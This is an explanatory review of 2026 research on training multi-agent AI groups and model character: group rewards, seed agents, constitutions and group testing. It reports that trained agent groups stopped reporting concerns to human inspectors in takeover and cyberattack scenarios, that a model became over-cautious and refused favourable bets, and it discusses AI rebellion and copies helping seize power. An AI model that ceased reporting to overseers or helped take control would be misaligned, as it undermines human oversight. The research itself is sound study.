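Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, used a group reward on a much larger scale. One agent acted as the CEO of a small organisation and could hire up to eight specialists. All the agents ran on the same 120-billion-parameter model and shared files and a message board. The training tasks came from 147 environments and included rebuilding software in another programming language, betting on sport and proving theorems. Each task had a time limit, which gave the agents a reason to divide the work. The limit rose from two hours to just over five during training.

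Zarov and colleagues ran each task 16 times, compared the organisations' total rewards, and gave every word written by every agent in an organisation the same advantage. They didn't try to work out which agents had earned the reward. Other developers have avoided this approach. Kimi K2.5's developers, for example, trained only the agent that hands out the work.

Equal credit can work because errors in assigning credit tend to cancel out over many runs. Suppose that checking a colleague's work raises an organisation's chance of success from 50% to 60%. Organisations that check will be above average more often than below it, so training favours checking. A pointless message is as common in failures as in successes, so on average training does not reinforce it. However, training needs many runs to separate the useful signal from the noise. Zarov and colleagues used between 200 and 900 sets of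 runs for each update of the model, and they are unsure whether equal credit alone would work with hundreds of agents.

After 200 updates, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average includes runs with a single agent. The trained model scored higher as an organisation with up to eight hires than as a single agent on 12 of the benchmarks, and its average advantage across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points. Its score on difficult mathematical proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%, but its score on one coding benchmark fell from 48.3% to 41.6%.

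Most of the organisation's advantage came from doing more work. A single agent that had to write as much as the whole organisation achieved about four-fifths of the gain. Eight agents working separately, with a further step to choose the best answer, scored within a point of the organisation's average. The organisation's clearest benefit was speed, since it took about a third of the single agent's time to write the same amount.

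### What changed during training, and what carried over

The way the agents worked together changed considerably:

| Behaviour | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Lead roles among hires, in software projects | 1% | 11% |
| Organisations in which an agent reviewed another's work | 40% | 67% |
| Teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help another | 10% | about 60% |
| Software plans that gave each agent a separate component | 71% | 36% |

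Some of this structure came from the researchers, who put a CEO in charge and penalised organisations for hiring too few agents. But they didn't tell the agents to appoint leads or review one another's work. These habits carried over to tasks outside the training set. On three software and engineering benchmarks, the share of plans that split the work by component fell from 62% to 17%.

Cooperation carried over less well to games in which the agents' interests conflicted. In a public goods game, agents gave about half of their money at training update 50, 81% at update 100, 31% at update 150 and about half at the end. When they could punish one another, they gave at least 94% throughout. In another game, eight agents each chose between a safe payoff and a better one that required six of them to take the risk. The share choosing the risky option fell from 98% to 56%. The agents mentioned the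 safe payoff more often in their reasoning, but the reasoning did not become more selfish.

*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) offers a likely explanation. It argues that a shared reward removes the conflict that makes cooperation difficult, and recommends training agents whose interests only partly align. An Avalon agent never gained in training by letting a teammate down, so it had no practice at trusting agents that might let it down. But Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison model on individual rewards, so something else in the training may have caused the change.

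The researchers did measure how groups treated outsiders, though not in a market. In one game, agents could spend tokens to harm another team. The share of tokens spent this way fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to 10–12%. Agents kept most of the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team, and never put more than 1% into a fund that helped both teams. Training therefore reduced hostility without making the agents more generous to outsiders.

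The agents also became less likely to report concerns to people outside the group. In one scenario, they could take control away from a human committee, and in another, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. They refused every time in both. But the share of groups that reported a concern to the inspector in the first scenario fell from 100% at update 50 to 7% or less from update 100 on. In the second, reports to the people running the test fell from 77% to zero. In a third scenario, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded it. A test that recorded only whether agents refuse to do harm would have missed this change.

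### One trained agent among four others

A developer can rarely train every agent that its own agent will meet. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore trained one *seed agent* and put it among untrained ones. They had a larger model, Kimi K2, play thousands of games, kept the examples in which it cooperated and gave principled reasons, and trained Qwen3-14B to imitate those examples instead of using a group reward.

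The main test is the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five play a Prisoner's Dilemma over ten rounds. In each round, each team's members speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. A team that defects alone gains 6 and the other loses 6. In three of the rounds, points are multiplied by 3, 5 and 10 respectively, which increases the temptation to defect.

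Teams of untrained Qwen3-14B agents voted to cooperate in 24.8% of rounds. The rate rose to 62.2% with one seed agent and four untrained ones, and to 95.6% with five seed agents. One seed agent has only one vote, so most of the rise to 62.2% had to come from its teammates. When Hsing and colleagues let the seed agent state its choice but not its reasons, cooperation reached only 38%, so its arguments accounted for about two-thirds of that rise.

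In teams of five, the effect depended on the story in the prompt. In separate runs, one seed agent raised cooperation from 38% to 80% when the game was about sharing computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% when it was about a trade war. In teams of ten, one seed agent raised cooperation to at least 98% with either story. In teams that had reached 92.6% cooperation with one seed agent, cooperation was still 64.3% after an untrained agent replaced it. The remaining agents could see the previous round's result, so they may have been responding to that rather than acting on a new conviction.

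The training also carried over to Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents must trade sugar and spice to survive. When the prompt told every agent to exploit others, a population of trained agents completed 91.5% of its trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents. But seed agents influenced others much less there, because agents met in pairs and a seed agent could not address everyone at once. Neutral untrained agents completed 34.8% of their trades with one another when there were no seed agents, and 38.2% when seed agents made up half the population.

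A tester could estimate this influence before forming a group, by giving one untrained agent a seed agent's speech and recording how its vote changes. Hsing and colleagues also used the same training method to make a seed agent argue for defection, and one such agent reduced cooperation among Llama 3.1 8B agents from 62% to 13%. They caution that spreading cooperation does harm too if the group is cooperating on something harmful. They did not test this, because the Red-Black Game counts both teams' payoffs and involves nobody else who could lose.

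## Choosing a model's character for its effect on groups

Rewarding a whole group can change how its agents behave, but nobody decides beforehand what character the model will end up with. In character training, the developer instead starts from a written description of the character it wants. Developers usually write this description with conversations in mind, but they could also choose the character for its effect on groups.

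### How a written character gets into a model

AI companies don't publish the full details of their character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, therefore built an open version and used it to give three small models each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a sycophantic one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a constitution, which here means a list of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous character's list includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
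2. Put the constitution in the prompt of a teacher model and have it answer many questions in character. Have the student, the model in training, answer the same questions without the constitution.
3. Train the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
4. Have the student write 10,000 texts about itself, such as a biography, and 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides in character. Then train it on those texts.

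The preference training lowers this quantity for each pair of answers, where c is the teacher's answer and r is the student's:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

Here π is the probability the student now assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the teacher's answer and halves the probability of the student's, the loss falls to 0.63. Maiya and colleagues also added terms that keep the training stable.

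A developer could take group outcomes into account at any of these steps, probably most easily in the list of questions. If some questions mention what other agents have done ("40 of the 49 others chose B"), the teacher's answers will shape how the student responds to others' choices as well as its manner. The developer could also try several constitutions and keep the one that leads to the best group outcomes. Or it could run a group with each of two answers and train the student on whichever led to the better result, though this would take far more compute than asking a teacher.

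The conversations in the last step already involve two copies of the student. Maiya and colleagues use them as further examples of the character and don't score their outcomes. A developer could keep only those in which, say, one copy corrected the other's mistake. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, so they would miss many of each other's errors. Conversations between two copies would also show little about how fifty copies behave together.

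### Training four models to be cautious

Risk appetite is a good trait to start with because researchers can specify exactly how much of it they want. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wanted risk-averse agents for a reason that has little to do with groups. Thornley and MacAskill had proposed that if an AI with bad aims disliked risk enough, it might accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion.

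All the constitutions describe an agent with the utility function −exp(−a·w), with risk aversion a = 0.01 per dollar. This agent prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, but it prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. The 12 versions differ in how many such examples they contain, whether they trace the utility curve, and whether they describe who the agent is ("I am risk-averse") or what it does in a given situation ("When a risk is small...").

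In this version of character training, the teacher is a copy of the student with the constitution in its prompt. The student writes an answer, and training scores each word by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that word to the student's. If the teacher gives a word 40% and the student gives it 20%, the score is log 2, or 0.69, so training makes the word more likely. The test offers a menu of bets with exact probabilities, and none of the training questions had that format.

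The table gives the results for the constitution that worked best on each model. In a risk-averse choice, the agent took the option that suits a = 0.01 over a long shot. The last two columns come from a test in which an agent can fail by being too cautious.

| Model | Risk-averse choices before | After training | With the constitution only in the prompt | Favourable bets taken before | After training |
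|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% | 79% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% | 68% | 63% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% | 82% | 62% |

Every model could follow the constitution when it was in the prompt, but only the Gemma models learned it well through training. All 12 constitutions made Gemma-4-31B take fewer favourable bets, lowering the rate from 82% to between 62% and 78%. Almost without exception, the more a constitution increased risk-averse choices, the more favourable bets the model turned down. The model seems to have learned general caution more than the intended degree of caution. Not every miss on this test is over-caution, since a risk-neutral agent would also choose wrongly on one of the questions. But the trained model was also too cautious on every question in a separate test with bets close to the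 point of indifference.

Dhoot and colleagues questioned only one agent at a time in all seven of their families of tests. There are at least three reasons to expect groups of agents to behave in ways that such tests don't predict.

The constitution's risk aversion doesn't extend to other people's money. An agent acting for a user is supposed to follow that user's risk preferences, so a market full of these agents might take as much risk as their users would. Gemma-4-31B's behavior was largely consistent with this exemption. It made risk-averse choices with a user's money 21% of the time before training and 21% to 29% after. Gemma-4-12B became more cautious with users' money too, and its rate rose from 23% to between 35% and 57%.

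Training also made all four models more impatient, meaning that they more often preferred a smaller reward now to a larger one later. On Qwen3.8-27B, the share of impatient answers rose from 33% to at least 68% with every constitution but one. The exception, about a friendly curator of minerals, still raised it to 53%, so part of the increase came from the training process itself. Impatience may do little harm in one agent with its own budget, but it could ruin the group in a common pool game, where agents have to hold back today so that the stock regrows. Nobody has run that experiment with these models.

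The third reason concerns agents that know they have copies. Dhoot and colleagues remark that an agent which treats its own choice as evidence of what its copies will choose may drift towards risk neutrality when each copy faces a separate bet. With this utility function, that depends on whether the agent applies its risk aversion to the copies' total or to their average. Suppose a thousand copies are each offered an independent bet that wins 100 or loses 50. An agent that uses the total values the thousand bets at about −830 and still refuses an almost certain gain of 25,000. An agent that uses the average values each bet at almost 25 and accepts, but it would still refuse if all the copies were betting on one event. In this example, changing "total" to "average" in the constitution would give the company what it wants in both cases. No test of a lone agent would show the difference unless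 it mentioned the copies.

### Rules chosen by how a society fares

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) selected rules directly by their effect on a group. They put the rules in the agents' prompts without training the model on them.

Six agents, in two teams of three, live on a grid of 36 squares for 40 turns. One team needs wood to build a shelter and the other needs stone and gems to build a market. An agent sees only the squares next to it. In each turn it can do one thing, such as move, gather, deposit what it carries, send a message, steal or attack. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited least. Hurting a rival therefore helps an agent survive as much as working harder does. The society's score is

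S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is the share of the building work completed, V is the share of agents alive at the end, and C is the frequency of aggression. Since the Overseer always removes four of the six agents, V can't exceed one third and the best possible score is 0.6.

The search for good rules works like breeding:

1. Keep three separate populations of ten constitutions each.
2. Pick a constitution, usually one of the best but one time in ten at random.
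3. Have a language model read how the society behaved under it and rewrite some of the rules.
4. Run the society twice under the new rules and average the scores.
5. Every five rounds, copy the best fifth of each population into its neighbours. Stop after 30 rounds, or earlier if ten pass without improvement.

The same model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote the rules and ran the agents. Each score in the table is an average over ten runs.

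| Rules | Score | Building work completed | Turns spent on communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard and put yourself first | 0 | 26% | 10% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 55% |
| Result of the search | 0.556 | 91% | 1% |

The winning constitution has seven rules, and when two conflict, the earlier one takes priority:

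1. Deposit needed resources immediately.
2. Keep your contributions above the level at which the Overseer would remove you.
3. When you carry nothing, gather what your team needs.
4. Move towards whatever your team lacks most.
5. Give surplus resources to nearby teammates.
6. Send a broadcast only to report a cluster of two or more resources.
7. Use no aggression unless attacked.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that concrete rules coordinate a group better than vague principles, because agents can predict one another and hardly need to talk. The gain over "be helpful, harmless and honest" came entirely from more building work. Neither group had any conflict, and both kept the maximum of two agents alive. Much of the improvement also seems to come from an individual habit. An agent told to be helpful would use its turn to broadcast its location while holding wood. A tester could have seen this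 by giving a single agent wood and watching what it did. The search was useful for finding that this habit mattered more than others.

The comparison with Claude's rules is less fair than it looks. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print never mentions the score. It explains the game in detail and states that there is no explicit winner. Claude also had no chance to revise its rules after seeing a run.

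The search is also somewhat unreliable. In three trials with a single population instead of three, the best scores were 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, and the last is hardly better than the vague principles' score.

The winning rules may also not carry over well to other settings, a question Kumar and colleagues leave to future work. Near-silence suits a game in which each agent can see what to do next, but in the experiments where every agent held a few facts that the others lacked, groups failed because their members shared too little. The permission to fight back never mattered, because nobody attacked. In a group with one aggressive member, the same permission could set off the kind of retaliation that spread through Grok's town.

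The two studies seem to support different ways of writing a constitution. Dhoot and colleagues got better results on all four models from statements of identity than from procedures, while in Kumar and colleagues' game a procedure such as "deposit first" worked better than "be helpful". Much of this difference comes from the tasks. Dhoot and colleagues wanted a disposition that would carry over to questions unlike those in training, whereas Kumar and colleagues tested their rules in the same game they had used to select them. A developer whose agents will meet in many settings is closer to Dhoot and colleagues' situation.

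### Many copies in Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). In *Claude's new constitution*, the company calls this document the "final authority" on how Claude should behave and says all other training should be consistent with it. The constitution applies to the general-access models, so one edit can eventually reach millions of conversations.

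Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine a thousand different users sending the same message, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". They say some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer. They also warn that, because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could make society's opinions more uniform, and that even a lie that looks justified in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

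These passages concern one model facing many people. The constitution gives shorter instructions for dealing with other agents. When one Claude agent directs others, they should treat it as they would a user or a client company, and it should treat their replies as information, not as orders. Claude should be courteous to outside agents that are courteous in return, and may become suspicious of those that show ill intent. This is a conditional response, like the rules of thumb in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it could lead to different results depending on how readily the agents become suspicious.

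The passage most relevant to the problem of copies is about seizures of power. In the past, someone who wanted to take power illegally needed many people to cooperate, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. Askell and colleagues want Claude to see itself as one, or perhaps many, of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such attempts.

But copies are a weaker safeguard than people unless their character is very reliable. Suppose an illegal order needs 1,000 officials to carry it out, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. About 100 will refuse, and almost certainly at least one will. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one model could do the work instead, and there is a 10% chance that the model's character would lead it to refuse. If the copies all react alike, there is a 90% chance that none of them refuses.

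OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which Maiya and colleagues describe as a list of desired traits that the company trains its models to follow.

### Should developers aim at populations?

The main argument for considering groups when choosing a model's character is that the developer is choosing it for a whole population, intentionally or not. A manager can balance a cautious trader by hiring a bold one, but a developer who makes a model cautious makes every copy cautious, and the copies' answers agree far more often than people's do. Kumar and colleagues consider principles written for a single assistant "fundamentally limited" in groups. They cite Carichon and colleagues, who want alignment to become a "dynamic and social process". De Marzo and colleagues reached a similar view after their groups got stuck in opinions that the model itself leaned against.

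On this view, nobody else has both the means and a reason to make the choice. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, individual users in large groups did better by switching to selfish agents, but everyone ended up worse off. An individual user has little reason to choose the character that is best for everyone, and can choose it for only a few agents.

However, the developer's control is limited. Under the rules set out by Askell and colleagues, client companies can give Claude another name and personality and change many of its default behaviours, within limits. The owner of a forum or a market can also change how thousands of agents behave by editing the instructions they all read, as Moltbook did. The developer mostly decides what agents do when nobody tells them otherwise.

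Critics can also point out that a developer doesn't know which other agents its own will meet. GPT-5 Mini kept prices steady among its own copies but not among trend-followers, and the agents that Piche and colleagues trained on a shared payoff were easy to exploit. A defender could reply that some groups are predictable, such as when one company's agent delegates work to eight copies of itself. In open settings, a developer can measure how its model responds to many kinds of agents, even if it can't choose which ones the model will meet.

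A harder problem is that different traits can produce the same outcome. If a developer selects a model because its town was calm, the model may take laws literally or may be averse to violence in general, and these traits will lead to different behaviour once the laws change. Kumar and colleagues partly address this with a search that, unlike training on a group's reward, produces rules people can read and edit, although the rules show only what the agents are supposed to do.

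Selecting for a group's success can also have effects outside the group. The reciprocity that protects cooperation in one game can sustain a cartel in another. Narrow targets are a broader concern because Askell and colleagues report that teaching Claude even quite narrow behaviour often changes its broader idea of what it is. They would rather train judgement and keep strict rules for cases where mistakes would be severe or predictability is essential. A model trained to keep silent because silence helped win a building game might conclude that it is the kind of agent that withholds information.

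Someone also has to decide what is good for a group. In their score, Kumar and colleagues gave building work more weight than survival, and survival more than peace. They found that their main results kept the same order under 27 sets of weights, but a real society has no agreed score. A company that shaped its agents to move public debate or markets towards its own idea of a good outcome would have much of the unchecked influence that Askell and colleagues warn about.

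The remaining objection is that rules and institutions may work better than character. Mechanisms such as reputation supported cooperation in *CoopEval*. Institutions also apply to every company's agents, and a platform can change them in an afternoon, whereas a new character requires new training and reaches only one company's models. Askell and colleagues also write that Claude need not act as the last line of defence.

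This is a strong argument against relying on character alone, but institutions also depend on the agents in them. GPT-5-mini's town had the same constitution as Claude's, but nobody voted. In Rehm's fishing groups, binding laws brought no clear improvement. Kumar and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the matter, because a list of rules in every agent's prompt counts equally as an institution and as a character.

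### Training traits and testing them in groups

A developer can take group effects into account without training for group success. It can train traits one at a time, as Dhoot and colleagues did, and run groups before release to decide which version to keep. Their 12 constitutions on four models make 48 trained models, not counting controls. A tester could measure how each model responds to what other agents do, use the results to calculate which groups look risky, and run only those groups live.

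The live groups should include homogeneous ones, mixed ones, and some with a stubborn or hostile member. Each should be run many times. If a group fails badly in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs will include no such failure, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Researchers outside the companies can begin without training a model themselves. Maiya and colleagues released all 33 of their trained models, one for each combination of character and base model. One of them is a sycophantic version of Llama 3.1 8B. Bertalanič and Fortuna have already run debates using Llama 3.1 8B, so repeating those debates with the sycophantic version would show how a trained trait affects a group.

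A developer could give different characters to different copies of its model instead of using group tests to find one best character. This is technically easy. Dhoot and colleagues trained only a small add-on to each model, which for Gemma-4-31B has less than 1% as many parameters as the model itself, so a company could store a dozen characters and assign one to each agent. In their constitutions, the degree of risk aversion is also a setting that a developer or client can change.

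Variety has limited benefit when groups form at random. In the collective risk game, a group does best when exactly half its members pay. If 64 agents each pay with a probability of one half, the group reaches its target 55% of the time. The success rate is also 55% when half the population always pays and half never does, because a random group of 64 will often contain too few payers. Success is guaranteed only if someone puts 32 of each type into every group, which again depends on institutions.

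Copies with different characters don't necessarily make different mistakes either. A bold copy and a cautious copy may both accept the same false report and differ only in how much they risk on it. There is also little experimental evidence that variety helps. Adding one disagreeable agent to a team never helped in Keluskar and colleagues' pilot, and cooperation was lower when Hishiki and colleagues gave their agents random personalities than when they gave them none.

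Character training may reduce the variety that already exists between companies' models. Maiya and colleagues had each of three models choose between pairs of traits thousands of times, then ranked about 150 traits by how often each model preferred them. The average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the same constitutions. Anthropic has released its constitution for anyone to use for any purpose, so if other developers trained their models on it, a group of several companies' models could become less varied.

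A developer would want no variety in how copies of a model respond to the most dangerous requests. If one copy in a thousand were willing to help with a chemical weapon, a person who asked a thousand randomly assigned copies would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that would help.
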